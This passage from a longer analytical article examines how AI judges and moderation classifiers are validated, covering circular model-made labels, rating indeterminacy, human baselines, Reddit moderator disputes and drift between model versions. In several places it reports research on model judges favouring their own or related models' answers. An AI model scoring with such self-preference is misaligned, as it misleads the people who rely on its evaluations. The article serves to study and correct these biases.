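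A moderation classifier gives only a label, so it has no prose style to inherit. In the study's nearest equivalent, the teachers wrote nothing and only chose the better of two answers. Students trained on those choices had a leakage score of 5.2%. This is reassuring about style, but a classifier trained on a panel's decisions can still learn the panel's mistakes.

### Training and testing on one panel's labels

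A company that trains a classifier on a panel's labels normally holds back some items for testing. This stops the classifier from scoring well by memorising individual items, but the panel labelled those items too. If the panel treats every use of "europoor" as a slur, the classifier can learn this from the training items and then be marked correct for it on the test.

The company also can't tell whether a new version is better. The related classifier in the example disagreed with the panel on 100 cases and was right on half of them. Suppose that after retraining it adopts the panel's label on 50 of the 100. Its agreement with the panel rises from 90% to 95% either way, but its true accuracy rises from 80% to 85% if the panel was right about those 50 and falls to 75% if the panel was wrong.

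Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, and found that the stronger model gained more when the two made different mistakes. A classifier closely related to the panel may therefore learn the least from the panel's labels and still score the best against them.

### Benchmarks with model-made answers

A public benchmark can spread one panel's errors to every developer that uses it. *OR-Bench* (2024) tests whether chatbots refuse harmless requests, and its moderator is a panel of GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. If such a panel wrongly labels a dangerous request as harmless, a chatbot that sensibly refuses it scores worse than one that shares the panel's mistake and answers.

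The benchmark's creators compared the panel with people on 100 items. Three paid workers, one of the researchers and the panel each labelled every item, and the majority label was treated as the true one. The panel scored higher than all three workers. But when the other four votes split evenly, the panel's own vote decided the label it was scored against. The workers had the same advantage, so this did not necessarily favour the panel. Still, the test measured agreement with the group's majority, so a worker who correctly disagreed with everyone else would have been marked wrong.

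Research on self-preference has the same weakness. HealthBench has no definitive verdicts on the answers that Pombal and colleagues tested, so they used a majority vote of five models as the answer key. Every model family in the study had a member on that panel. If a judge and the panel member from its family made the same generous mistake and other members agreed, the mistake was counted as correct. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that their figures probably understate the bias for this reason. Roytburg and colleagues also relied on model-made labels for subjective tasks such as summarising, and recommend that future studies use human labels.

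Even a benchmark with reliable labels can include answers written by the models it tests as judges. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests how well models pick the best of several answers, and its safety questions use answers from a pool of 12 models that includes GPT-4o and four versions of Llama. GPT-4o may therefore have to choose between its own answer and another model's. If the labels are accurate, self-preference would lower its score as a judge, because picking its own answer over a better one would count as an error.

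### If the panel's labels are right

A defender of model-made labels can reply that circularity does no harm where the panel is right, because a classifier that matches a correct label should be scored as correct even if it is related to the models on the panel.

This is true of any single item, and it limits how much circularity can distort a comparison when the panel makes few errors. As in the Meta example, correcting one label changes the gap between two classifiers by at most two items. If the panel is wrong on 1% of items, the gap can be off by at most two percentage points. A company comparing classifiers ten points apart could then safely ignore circularity.

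Tests made up mostly of clear cases can still rank the wrong classifier first when the candidates have similar accuracy. Suppose the company adds 9,000 clear cases to the 1,000 boundary cases, and the panel and both classifiers label all the clear cases correctly. The panel is then wrong on 2% of the whole test. Against the panel's labels, the related classifier scores 99.0% and the unrelated one 97.4%, although their true accuracies are 98% and 99%.

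The company can't solve this by removing the items that the panel got wrong. On the 800 boundary cases with correct labels, the related classifier classifies 750 correctly and the unrelated one 720, so the worse classifier still scores higher. Correcting the other 200 labels restores the true ranking, because the related classifier gets only 50 of those cases right, while the unrelated one gets 180.

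The same danger applies to tests that keep only items on which models agree. Pombal and colleagues found that removing criteria with low agreement between judges reduced self-preference. But for a content policy, filtering by agreement would discard many boundary cases and keep the errors that all the judges share.

A bolder defence is that the panel made no errors. If Hart is right that some cases have no correct label until someone decides them, the panel's decision settles what the company's policy is, and the related classifier's 90% score accurately measures how well it follows that policy. This use of the score is reasonable if the company calls it consistency with the panel, but the score is no evidence that either the panel or the classifier applies the rule as its writers would.

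### Hiding names and excluding relatives

Hiding who wrote each answer is the simplest precaution against favouritism, but it does little. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges every author's name on 200 of the medical questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. Judges evidently respond to something in the answers themselves, as they did with their students' answers.

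Warning the judge about self-preference doesn't seem to help either. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) put such a warning in Llama 3.1 8B's prompt, and it corrected none of the model's biased votes. Altering the model's internal activity corrected up to 97% of them, but the versions that corrected biased votes also changed 47% to 93% of the votes in which the model had rightly preferred its own summary.

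Excluding judges from the candidate's family is more effective against favouritism, since a judge with no vote cannot favour any candidate. Apartsin and Aperstein tried it, and no score changed by more than 0.016. However, it means that candidates from different companies face different panels. If the strictest judge is excluded when its own company's model is the candidate, that model gets a more lenient panel than its rivals. On boundary cases, the candidates could in effect be tested on different policies. A panel unrelated to any of the candidates would avoid this, if the company can find one.

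But excluding related judges cannot remove an interpretation of the policy that the classifier shares with unrelated judges. Suppose a classifier treats "europoor" as a slur even when Europeans use it about themselves, and the company removes every related judge from the panel. If the remaining judges interpret the rule the same way, they will still label these comments as violations, and the classifier will be scored as correct even though no judge favoured it. The arithmetic in the example depends only on how many errors the models share, not on who made them.

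A less accurate classifier could outscore a more accurate one without an unusual overlap in errors. Kohli's nine judges, most of them from different companies, had an average error correlation of 0.39. If the panel and a classifier from another company had that correlation and were each wrong on 200 of the 1,000 cases, they would share about 102 errors. The classifier would then agree with the panel on about 80% of cases, compared with 74% for the more accurate, independent classifier. The correlation could be higher or lower for content policies, but the less accurate classifier would score higher at any correlation above about 0.19.

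Apartsin and Aperstein's own experiments show how a shared error can make a panel fail. Their system gives more weight to judges that agree with the rest. It worked well when they added six judges that answered at random to four competent ones, because the random judges did not agree with each other. But when they combined four competent judges with five that had the same systematic error, the system gave all the weight to those five and reversed the ranking. Apartsin and Aperstein expect judges from different companies to be independent enough to prevent this, but the evidence on shared errors gives reason to doubt it.

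### Human labels as an outside check

To detect a shared reading, the company needs labels that don't come from the related models. Policy experts could label a random sample of the boundary cases without seeing the panel's answers. On that sample, the related classifier would be right about 80% of the time and the unrelated one about 90%, apart from sampling error.

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose the weights of their model judges and the threshold for an unacceptable response to match parents' and clinicians' judgments of 1,021 chatbot responses. They then checked the panel of model judges against held-back labels from parents. Li, Sun and colleagues used human choices to compare several corrections for a GPT-4 judge that favoured its student models. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples cut the bias in its errors from 17.8 to 7.3, while extra instructions and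 paraphrased answers did not reduce it.

Human labels provide an outside check only if the panel has no part in producing them, so the majority vote in *OR-Bench* would not qualify. The choice of cases for human review also matters. A company might save money by sending experts only the cases on which the panel and a classifier disagree. With the related classifier, the experts would review 100 cases and find 50 of the panel's 200 errors, missing the 150 that the classifier shares. With the unrelated classifier, they would review 260 cases and find 180 of the panel's errors. The unrelated classifier would therefore be much better for checking the panel, despite scoring worse against the panel's labels.

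## How model judges compare with human raters on disputed cases

A company that checks a model judge against human labels usually reports one figure, such as the percentage of items on which the two agree. That figure depends mostly on the clear items. Suppose a test has 900 clear items and 100 boundary cases, and the judge matches the human label on 99% of the clear items and half of the boundary cases. Its overall agreement is 891 + 50 = 941 items, or 94.1%. A judge that matched on 70% of the boundary cases would score 96.1%, and one that matched on none of them would still score 89.1%. Reporting kappa instead hardly helps, because if half the items are violations, 94.1% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.88, which looks excellent.

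Meta claims that its systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people, but that figure is the same kind of average. A company can avoid the problem by reporting boundary cases separately, though the human labels for those cases are in doubt.

### When a rater finds both labels reasonable

Most labelling forms make the rater choose one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with a form on which raters give a response set, ticking every answer they consider reasonable. A moderator who thinks the europoor comment could fairly go either way would tick both boxes, but on a forced-choice form they would have to pick one, and might do so out of a habit of leaving comments up when in doubt.

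People and models may break such ties differently. Suppose a group of moderators finds both labels reasonable for each of 100 comments, and a company tests two judges on them:

| Rater | Labels the rater accepts as reasonable | Label under forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators | Both | Does not violate |
| Judge A | Both | Violates |
| Judge B | Only "does not violate" | Does not violate |

Judge A interprets the rule exactly as the moderators do, but under forced choice it agrees with them on none of the 100 comments. Judge B treats every comment as clear, and its forced choices match the moderators' on all 100. A company that looked only at forced choices would choose Judge B.

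More forced-choice labels would not reveal the mistake. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, proves that forced choices do not determine raters' response sets (the labels they find reasonable), even if raters make no errors. The exception is a form with an answer for every combination of reasonable labels, such as a "maybe" that raters must choose whenever they find both labels reasonable.

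The earlier version also tested how much this matters for labelling toxic comments. The researchers compared five judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small and Mistral Large) on Civil Comments, a public dataset of comments that people rated for toxicity. The dataset contains only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how likely a rater who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" was to also accept "toxic" as reasonable. They varied this probability, β, and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would have accepted that label.

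For each value of β, the researchers measured how often a judge agreed with the human raters on whether to allow a comment. The usual validation method, which picks the judge that most often matches the most common human answer, chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet every time.

| β | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best of the five judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 61% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| 0.1 | 66% | 66% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
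| 0.2 | 68% | 68% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| 0.3 | 55% | 84% (Mistral Small) |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% (Mistral Small) |

At β = 0.3, the usual choice did about a third worse than the best one, which is consistent with the 34% in this version's summary. The published version covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, and the largest loss it reports is 31%.

The result depends heavily on β. The usual method picked the best judge for values up to 0.2. Higher values also change what counts as toxic. If 20% of raters call a comment toxic and β is 0.4, then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52% are assumed to accept the label. The comment then counts as toxic even though four in five raters didn't call it that. Mistral Small matched people on only 6% of comments at β = 0 and on all of them at β = 0.4, presumably because it flagged almost everything and almost everything counted as toxic at the higher value. Nobody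 asked the raters what other labels they would have accepted, so it is unknown how often forced choice picks the wrong toxicity judge in practice.

### A fair human baseline

Even with good labels, a company needs to know how well a person would have done on the same items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) explains two ways a model can seem to beat people without being any better. Its data come from software engineering, where raters score the quality of code and of text about code, but the same statistical problems arise with moderators.

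Pooling human labels can make a model judge look better than the moderators it is compared with. Suppose that on boundary cases each moderator and the model judge independently give the more common label 80% of the time. Two moderators then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. A majority of three moderators gives the more common label 89.6% of the time, so the judge agrees with that majority on 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 ≈ 74% of cases. The judge seems to beat the moderators by six points, although it is no better than any one of them. The comparison is fair if each moderator is also scored against the majority of the others. With four moderators, each would be scored against a majority of three and would also get 74%.

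The other problem comes from how the disputed items are selected. If a team selects only the comments that two particular moderators labelled differently, the moderators' agreement on those comments is zero by definition. A third rater has to side with one of the two on each comment, so their average agreement with the pair is 50%, whether the rater is an experienced colleague, a model or a coin flip.

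He, Shan and colleagues looked for both effects in three existing sets of ratings: 1,163 code summaries with three raters each, 400 commit messages (programmers' notes describing a change) with six raters each, and 124 pieces of code that nine students had rated for readability. The raters often disagreed. On 45% to 50% of the commit messages, depending on the question, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4.

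In all three sets, the original study's best judge did worse overall than a held-out human rater. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo appeared to do better than people on some disputed items. For the commit messages, the fair baseline reduced GPT-4's lead in judging how well a message explained the reason for a change. For the code summaries, when the researchers put a human rater in the judge's place, that person showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4 Turbo. Three much newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on the old judges.

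### Real disputes between moderators

The Reddit logs that contain the europoor comment can be used to test model judges on real moderation disputes. Alipour and colleagues collected 4.3 million approvals and removals by 783 human moderators and 67 bots. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, had taken conflicting actions on it. The 24 subreddits are not typical of Reddit, because all had chosen to publish their logs and most were political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism.

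The researchers tested the models on 1,000 cases from each subreddit. Half the cases were disputed, and each half had equal numbers of final approvals and removals. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals. A coin toss would score 0.50 on a set with as many approvals as removals, and less on an uneven set.

| Model | People only, no dispute | Dispute involving a bot | Dispute between people | Bot involved, no dispute |
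|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Every model did worse on disputes between people than on undisputed human decisions, by 0.06 to 0.21. Llama 70B's drop from 0.61 to 0.51 is well outside the margin of error. But the models did almost as well on disputes involving a bot as on undisputed human decisions. Most of the bot disputes were routine corrections, in which a person restored a harmless comment that a keyword filter had removed.

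It is unclear how common such corrections are. Alipour and colleagues write that 46% of disputed cases included a bot, but also that a bot acted first and a person last in 87%. These figures cannot both be shares of cases, but they are compatible if the 46% is a share of actions. In a typical dispute, a bot removes a comment and a person restores it, so bots would take about half of the actions even if they were involved in nine out of ten disputes.

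If that is right, the well-known "one in seven" is also a share of actions. Every dispute takes at least two actions, so the 578,251 disputed actions would cover at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments, or one in 13. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The researchers also measured how well a comment's text predicts what finally happened to it. They trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on four fifths of the cases and had it predict the remaining fifth, and repeated this until it had predicted every case. Each case then got the score

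log₂ p(outcome given the text) − log₂ p(outcome).

Suppose half of all cases end in removal. If RoBERTa gives a removed comment an 80% chance of removal, the score is log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.68 bits. If it gives a 10% chance, the score is about −2.3 bits, meaning the text led the model toward the wrong outcome. Disputes between people scored lower than undisputed human decisions at almost every point of the range. Disputes involving a bot scored higher than either.

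Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputes between people are intrinsically hard and that more capable models may not be enough to settle them. Their measure supports the narrower claim that such disputes are hard for a small model to predict from the comment alone.

### What the low scores on Reddit mean

A macro-F1 of 0.61 is poor for cases that no moderator disputed. On those cases, Llama 8B and Qwen 7B did as well as GPT-5 Mini and Llama 70B. If the comments had required subtle reading, the larger models should have done better. More likely, the models lacked the information they needed.

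The six models saw each comment and the subreddit's rules but not the thread, which moderators could open. Nearly 40% of the comments in the logs were there because moderators had put the whole thread under review, so the reason for removing one of them could lie in somebody else's post. One comment that moderators disputed and finally removed begins "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" and mentions buying during quiet moments at work. Nothing in it suggests a violation. Today's models are far stronger, but they would probably struggle with that comment too if they saw nothing else.

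The low scores on undisputed cases involving a bot may partly reflect incorrect labels. The bot's decision was often treated as correct because nobody had reversed it. In some political subreddits, AutoModerator removed comments for containing "idiot" or "insane", including one by a user who described scrolling through the comments "like an idiot". Human moderators rarely reversed these removals, so a model that sensibly approved that comment would lose points.

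If one moderator approves a comment and another removes it, a model must agree with exactly one of them, and the answer key treats only the last decision as correct. In disputes with only two actions, a model that matches the last action 51% of the time matches the first one 49% of the time. The last moderator's slightly greater experience is only a weak reason to prefer their decision.

The researchers also compared Llama 70B with each individual moderator in the disputes, whether or not that moderator made the final decision. For an average removal decision, the model agreed with the moderator about 53% of the time, with a typical range of 46% to 60% across subreddits. Agreement rose to about 65% when the comment's text was two standard deviations clearer than average, but only to about 56% when the moderator's experience was two standard deviations above average.

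The study has no human baseline, because no moderator from outside the dispute labeled the same comments using the same rules. Such a moderator might also have scored about 0.5, since the cases were chosen because moderators disagreed about them. The results are a good reason not to let these models settle such disputes from the comment alone, but they do not show that a person with the same information would do better.

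### Small checks on newer judges

Recent studies often check a model judge against people on a small sample, and the make-up of that sample can matter more than the choice of judge. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) sorted about 2.5 million chatbot responses into six types. One type, safe help, covers limited assistance that leaves out the dangerous part of what the user wanted. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled each response under three different prompts, and other models settled most of the disagreements among the labels.

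One person then labelled 105 responses from Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. These labels matched the automated ones on 72 responses (68.6%), with a kappa of 0.56.

| Person's label | Responses | Automated label agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 38 | 35 |
| Refusal | 21 | 18 |
| Clarifying question | 15 | 14 |
| Safe help | 27 | 5 |
| Treating quoted text as data, not as instructions | 4 | 0 |

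Safe help, a category between compliance and refusal, accounted for 22 of the 33 disagreements. Of those 22 responses, 15 were automatically labeled compliance and 6 refusal. If safe help had made up 5% of the sample instead of 26%, and nothing else had changed, overall agreement would have been about 83%. A company could therefore get a higher agreement rate just by testing fewer safe-help responses.

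The disagreements don't necessarily mean the judge was wrong. The human rater and the judge both saw the response without the request, and the same paragraph of general advice could fully comply with one request and be safe help with another. There was also only one human rater, so it is impossible to know whether a second would have agreed with the judge.

Some studies also compare model judges with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a policy for how chatbots should behave socially. It forbids, for example, unprompted flattery and offering the chatbot as a replacement for human company. Claude Opus 4.6 applied the policy to responses from 26 models, with 3,147 checks per model. The ranking of the models hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro judged instead, with a correlation of at least 0.96.

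When two model judges rank chatbots in the same order, the ranking is more credible, but their agreement is weak evidence about individual labels. Suppose one judge labels every borderline compliment as flattery and another labels none of them as flattery. If all the chatbots give such compliments about equally often, both judges will still rank them in the same order. Human raters might agree with either judge's labels, or with neither's.

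A judge can also be consistent with itself and still differ from people. Llama's labels under the three prompts had an average kappa of 0.75 with each other, compared with 0.56 between the final labels and the person's, though the two figures come from different samples. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how much judges' scores varied from run to run on text-generation tasks and found that judges are not always self-consistent.

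### An examiner whom no model agreed with

The votes of Kohli's panel were a poor guide to how people divided, and an experiment with law examiners gives a more extreme example. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers to questions from a mock Thai bar exam, using the same questions, official answers and marking rules.

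All 29 graders gave similar marks to the ten answers for which the rules made the right mark fairly clear. The other five answers concerned a company director's power to bind the company. Some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decided the case. Under the rules, a correct answer earns 0 or 1 out of 10 if its reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if its reasoning is good, but the rules don't specify which description fits an answer with a missing citation. Two examiners gave such answers between 6 and 8, while the third gave them 1 or 2.

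Most of the models marked like the two generous examiners, rather than splitting two to one as the examiners had. On the three answers that raised the problem, 22 of the 26 models had average marks in or near the generous range, and three fell between the generous and strict ranges. GPT-5.4 Nano averaged 2.3, close to the strict examiner, but its individual marks were not consistently in the strict range. The generous group included large and small models from many companies. Eight of the models had also taken the exam, and those that scored higher were no more likely to mark strictly.

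Three leading models agreed with one another more than the examiners did across the 15 answers, but this doesn't show that they applied the rules more reliably. Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa but also works for marks on a scale, was 0.77 for the models and 0.36 for the examiners. On the ten clear answers, both groups scored 0.75. The models agreed more overall because they nearly all adopted the same reading where two were defensible.

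The evidence is weak because it consists of three answers to one question, and the minority is one examiner who may be unusually strict. Akarajaradwong and colleagues add that the usual way of choosing a judge would make the problem worse, because a model that agreed with the strict examiner would match the human panel less well than a generous model and so would not be chosen. That is a sound warning about future judges, but it does not explain their own result, because they picked the 26 models for variety.

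Marking an essay is a different job from applying a content policy. Still, if one in three human moderators would let people mock themselves, a company should not assume that model judges would split the same way.

### Rater groups and languages

A single agreement figure can hide poor agreement on content from one group of users, just as it can hide poor agreement on boundary cases. Suppose 90% of a test's items are in English, and the judge agrees with people on 95% of those and 75% of the items in other languages. Overall agreement is 93%. If agreement in the other languages fell to 55%, the overall figure would still be 91%. Meta's employees complained that its AI systems missed nuance, especially outside English, and an overall average could easily hide that problem.

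Judging text in a language other than English does not necessarily make models disagree with human raters. In the bar exam study, models marking Thai essays matched the examiners well wherever the rules were clear. But those essays were formal legal answers, and slang such as "europoor" is harder to judge because how it comes across depends on who uses it and where. *EUDAIMONIA* includes only messages in English, so it does not address this question.

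Human labels also depend on who the raters are. Suppose 70 American and 30 European moderators label comments in which Europeans mock themselves. The Americans all label every comment a violation, and the Europeans all label every comment acceptable. A judge that always agrees with the Americans scores 100% against the majority label and 0% against the Europeans' labels. If the company publishes only the first figure, readers can't tell that the judge disagrees with the European moderators on every comment.

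Real groups overlap far more than this, which makes it easy to find a bias that isn't there. Alipour and colleagues cite earlier research showing that item difficulty can distort comparisons between models and people. If the American moderators labelled mostly clear comments and the Europeans mostly boundary cases, a judge would agree more with the Americans even if it had no bias towards either group. Both groups should therefore label the same comments.

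The left-out-rater method works here too. The judge's 68% agreement with a typical European moderator on boundary cases is close to the human level if two European moderators agree with each other on only 70%. If the moderators agree with each other on 90%, the judge is clearly missing something they share, which might be knowledge of how Europeans use a word or a view about what people should be free to say.

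### When a disagreement is the model's mistake

If a model judge and a human moderator disagree about 100 comments, counting all 100 as the judge's mistakes assumes that the moderator was always right. A better check is to have policy experts review each comment in its thread, without knowing who gave which label. They should be able to answer "violates", "does not violate" or "either is reasonable".

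Some disagreements will be plain errors by the judge. If it removes the europoor comment for insulting another user, it has the facts wrong, because the writer mentions nobody else. It also makes an error if it enforces a rule the subreddit does not have, or if it changes its verdict when someone moves an irrelevant exception to the top of the prompt.

On other comments the judge will be right and the recorded label wrong, because a moderator was careless or nobody reviewed a keyword filter's removal. Counting these disagreements as model errors would lower the judge's score for correct decisions.

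The judge will also have got some comments wrong because it wasn't given the thread. The subreddit has reason to complain about those, but the fix is to supply the thread, and buying a more capable model may not help.

If the experts answer "either is reasonable", neither the judge nor the moderator has made a mistake. But if the moderators later decide that people may mock themselves, and add this to the rule the judge receives, a judge that still removes such comments is wrong.

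A model judge can shift a policy's boundary even when each of its verdicts is defensible. Suppose 100 comments could reasonably go either way, and a subreddit's moderators would remove about 50 of them. If the judge removes 95, no single decision is clearly wrong, but the subreddit becomes much stricter than its moderators would have made it. To notice this, the company has to count how often the judge decides each way on disputed cases, as well as how often it agrees with people.

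## How the policy in force can change while its text stays the same

A model judge can make a subreddit stricter than its moderators intended, and it can also become stricter over time. Suppose the judge removed 40 of 100 debatable comments in March and would remove 60 of the same 100 in June. If nobody has amended the rule, the effective policy has drifted. Drift here means a change in the labels a system gives the same items under the same written policy.

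Removal counts alone cannot reveal drift. Suppose a subreddit gets 1,000 abusive comments a month, all of which the judge removes, and 2,000 comments in which people mock themselves, of which it removes 20%. That makes 1,400 removals. The next month there are 1,800. Any of three changes could explain the increase, but only the last would be drift. Members may have posted 4,000 self-mocking comments, with the judge still removing 20% of them. The moderators may have amended the rule to forbid the word "europoor" outright, which caught another 400 comments. Or the judge may have started removing 40% of the usual 2,000 self-mocking comments.

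Relabelling an old batch of comments with the current system distinguishes between these explanations. If only the members' behaviour has changed, the old comments keep their old labels. If the labels change, the moderators' records should show whether someone amended the rule. The batch needs several runs, because a model judge can give the same comment different labels on the same day.

### One golden set, many boundaries

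Pinterest's test of several raters on its golden set for adult content gives an idea of how far a boundary could move. Besides accuracy, Tian and colleagues report the share of the set that each rater labelled as violating, as a percentage-point difference from one human reviewer's share.

| Model | Balanced prompt | Prompt tuned for few false positives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +15.0 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | +13.8 | not tested |
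| GPT-4o | +11.9 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +33.2 | +29.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +37.3 | +26.9 |

On 1,000 such items, GPT-5 with the cautious prompt would flag 60 fewer than the single human reviewer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the balanced prompt would flag 373 more. The majority vote of three human reviewers differed from the single reviewer by only 1 point.

These gaps are a poor guide to how much content each model would flag on Pinterest itself, because about half of the golden set violates the policy, while ordinary traffic is mostly harmless. The table also compares different models at one time, so it shows what could happen if one model were carelessly swapped for another, but it doesn't track changes in Pinterest's system.

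Such a swap would have been hard to detect from accuracy. GPT-5 with the cautious prompt and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the balanced prompt were almost equally accurate, but the shares of items they flagged differed by 39 percentage points because GPT-5 missed violations and Gemini flagged permitted items.

### New versions behind an old name

A company that uses a model over the internet may not know when the provider changes it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. The share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 21% to 5%. Its accuracy at telling primes from composites, on a test with equal numbers of each, fell from 84% to 51% because the June version called nearly every number composite. It had apparently stopped working through the steps the prompt asked for.

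Those models are long obsolete, but providers still update models without renaming them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

The longest record in content moderation comes from Perspective API, a free Google tool that scores how toxic a comment is. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used it to rescore about 99,000 short texts that it had scored before September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 texts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

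The change also affected how other systems ranked. HELM, a public benchmark, used Perspective to compare the toxicity of 37 language models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same answers after the change, 13 models got a different result, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

Some of Perspective's changes were improvements. Its first version handled comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" badly, and *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) shows more equal performance by the fifth version. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) accept that new slurs and coded language made retraining necessary. They criticize Google's Jigsaw unit for retraining the model without letting users keep an old version and without publishing a log of changes.

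AI developers' own policies can shift in the same way. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked chatbots to reproduce 3,121 fixed Wikipedia pages and counted the refusals. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20% to 60%. OpenAI's separate moderation classifier showed no such rise and changed only when OpenAI released a public update.

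The jump is less dramatic than it sounds because each topic had only about ten pages. GPT-4.1 also gave the length of the text as the reason for about 70% of its refusals, so many of them may have had nothing to do with a content policy. Refusals also vary by chance. When Dai and colleagues reran a page on anti-abortion movements that GPT-4.1 had never refused before, it refused 75 times out of 100. With only one run every two weeks, random variation can therefore look like a policy change. Dai and colleagues still concluded from the reruns that refusals about abortion had probably increased.

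A company monitoring a hosted judge would look for labels on old items that change at about the same time, by more than they usually vary between runs, when the company has no record of a matching change.

### Upgrades that a company chooses

A company that controls when it upgrades its judge can test the new version before switching. Newer judges are not necessarily stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The table shows the change in the average score, in standard deviations, and what share of the top 30% of proposals changed.

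| Upgrade | Change in average score | Change in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, within the margin of error | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The main problem with the new Mistral model, which the average doesn't show, is that it gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, so someone who read a few would probably have noticed nothing wrong. When the model was asked only to list defects, its answers did distinguish good proposals from flawed ones.

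Each kind of change needs a different response. If a new judge simply scores everything higher, a platform that removes posts above a certain score can raise the threshold. But if the judge ranks posts in a different order, no threshold restores the old decisions, and the platform has to label the posts again. The platform should not use a judge that gives nearly everything the same score.

A change in order can also alter the policy while the removal rate stays the same. A new judge could start removing ten kinds of joke and stop removing ten others without changing the total, so monitoring has to compare labels item by item.

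Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found shifts in strictness in all five judge upgrades tested on student essays, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A school that changed judges between two years could see its pupils' marks fall by that much even if their writing was no worse. Agreement with human marks also changed in four of the five upgrades, although Sunkavalli had expected it to often stay the same. A team that tracks this agreement may therefore notice many upgrades without measuring strictness.

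These studies show that judges shift, but not how many policy labels would change, because proposals and essays are scored on a scale while a content label is usually a yes or no. The closest evidence, from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), is more reassuring. Current models from different companies made highly consistent decisions on posts, and their differences followed a pattern. Gemini 3.5 labelled some posts as porn that Gemma 4 had labelled as sexual or figurative content. If a platform that bans porn but tolerates suggestive pictures switched from Gemma to Gemini, it would become stricter on those posts and hardly change elsewhere.

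### Edited prompts and new error targets

Editing the judge's prompt can move the boundary even if the model stays the same. To imitate an unannounced change in scoring policy, *Who Drifted* (2026) kept the same model and scale and added just one sentence, which told the judge to be strict, penalise every error and choose the lower score when torn between two. In a moderation prompt, "when in doubt, remove" would have the same effect. An engineer might add it after a week of missed violations without changing the rule that users read.

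Weng and colleagues found that rewording safety policies can matter even when the meaning stays the same. The effect also depends on the model. Rewording Zhang and Yang's prompt partly restored the new Mistral model's range of scores but left the old model's scores unchanged. A prompt that worked well with one version may therefore fail with the next. If a company changes the prompt and the model on the same day, it can find out which change moved its labels by running the old prompt on the new model and the new prompt on the old one.

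Companies often keep poor records of these edits. Hartmann and colleagues point out that tools such as Llama Guard let whoever writes the prompt define what counts as harmful. They add that people track versions of their prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models.

A company may also change which kind of mistake it most wants to avoid. Pinterest's two GPT-5 prompts differed in this way, and the balanced one caught more violations but also flagged more permitted items. If a judge rates the europoor comment as slightly more likely than not to break the rule, it will remove the comment under a balanced prompt but leave it up under one that is cautious about removals.

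When only the error target moves, the share of violations the judge catches and the share of permitted items it flags rise or fall together, whereas a judge that improves catches more violations and flags fewer permitted items. A single accuracy figure can hide a change in the error target, because a drop in one kind of error may offset a rise in the other.

### Policy text rewritten to suit the model

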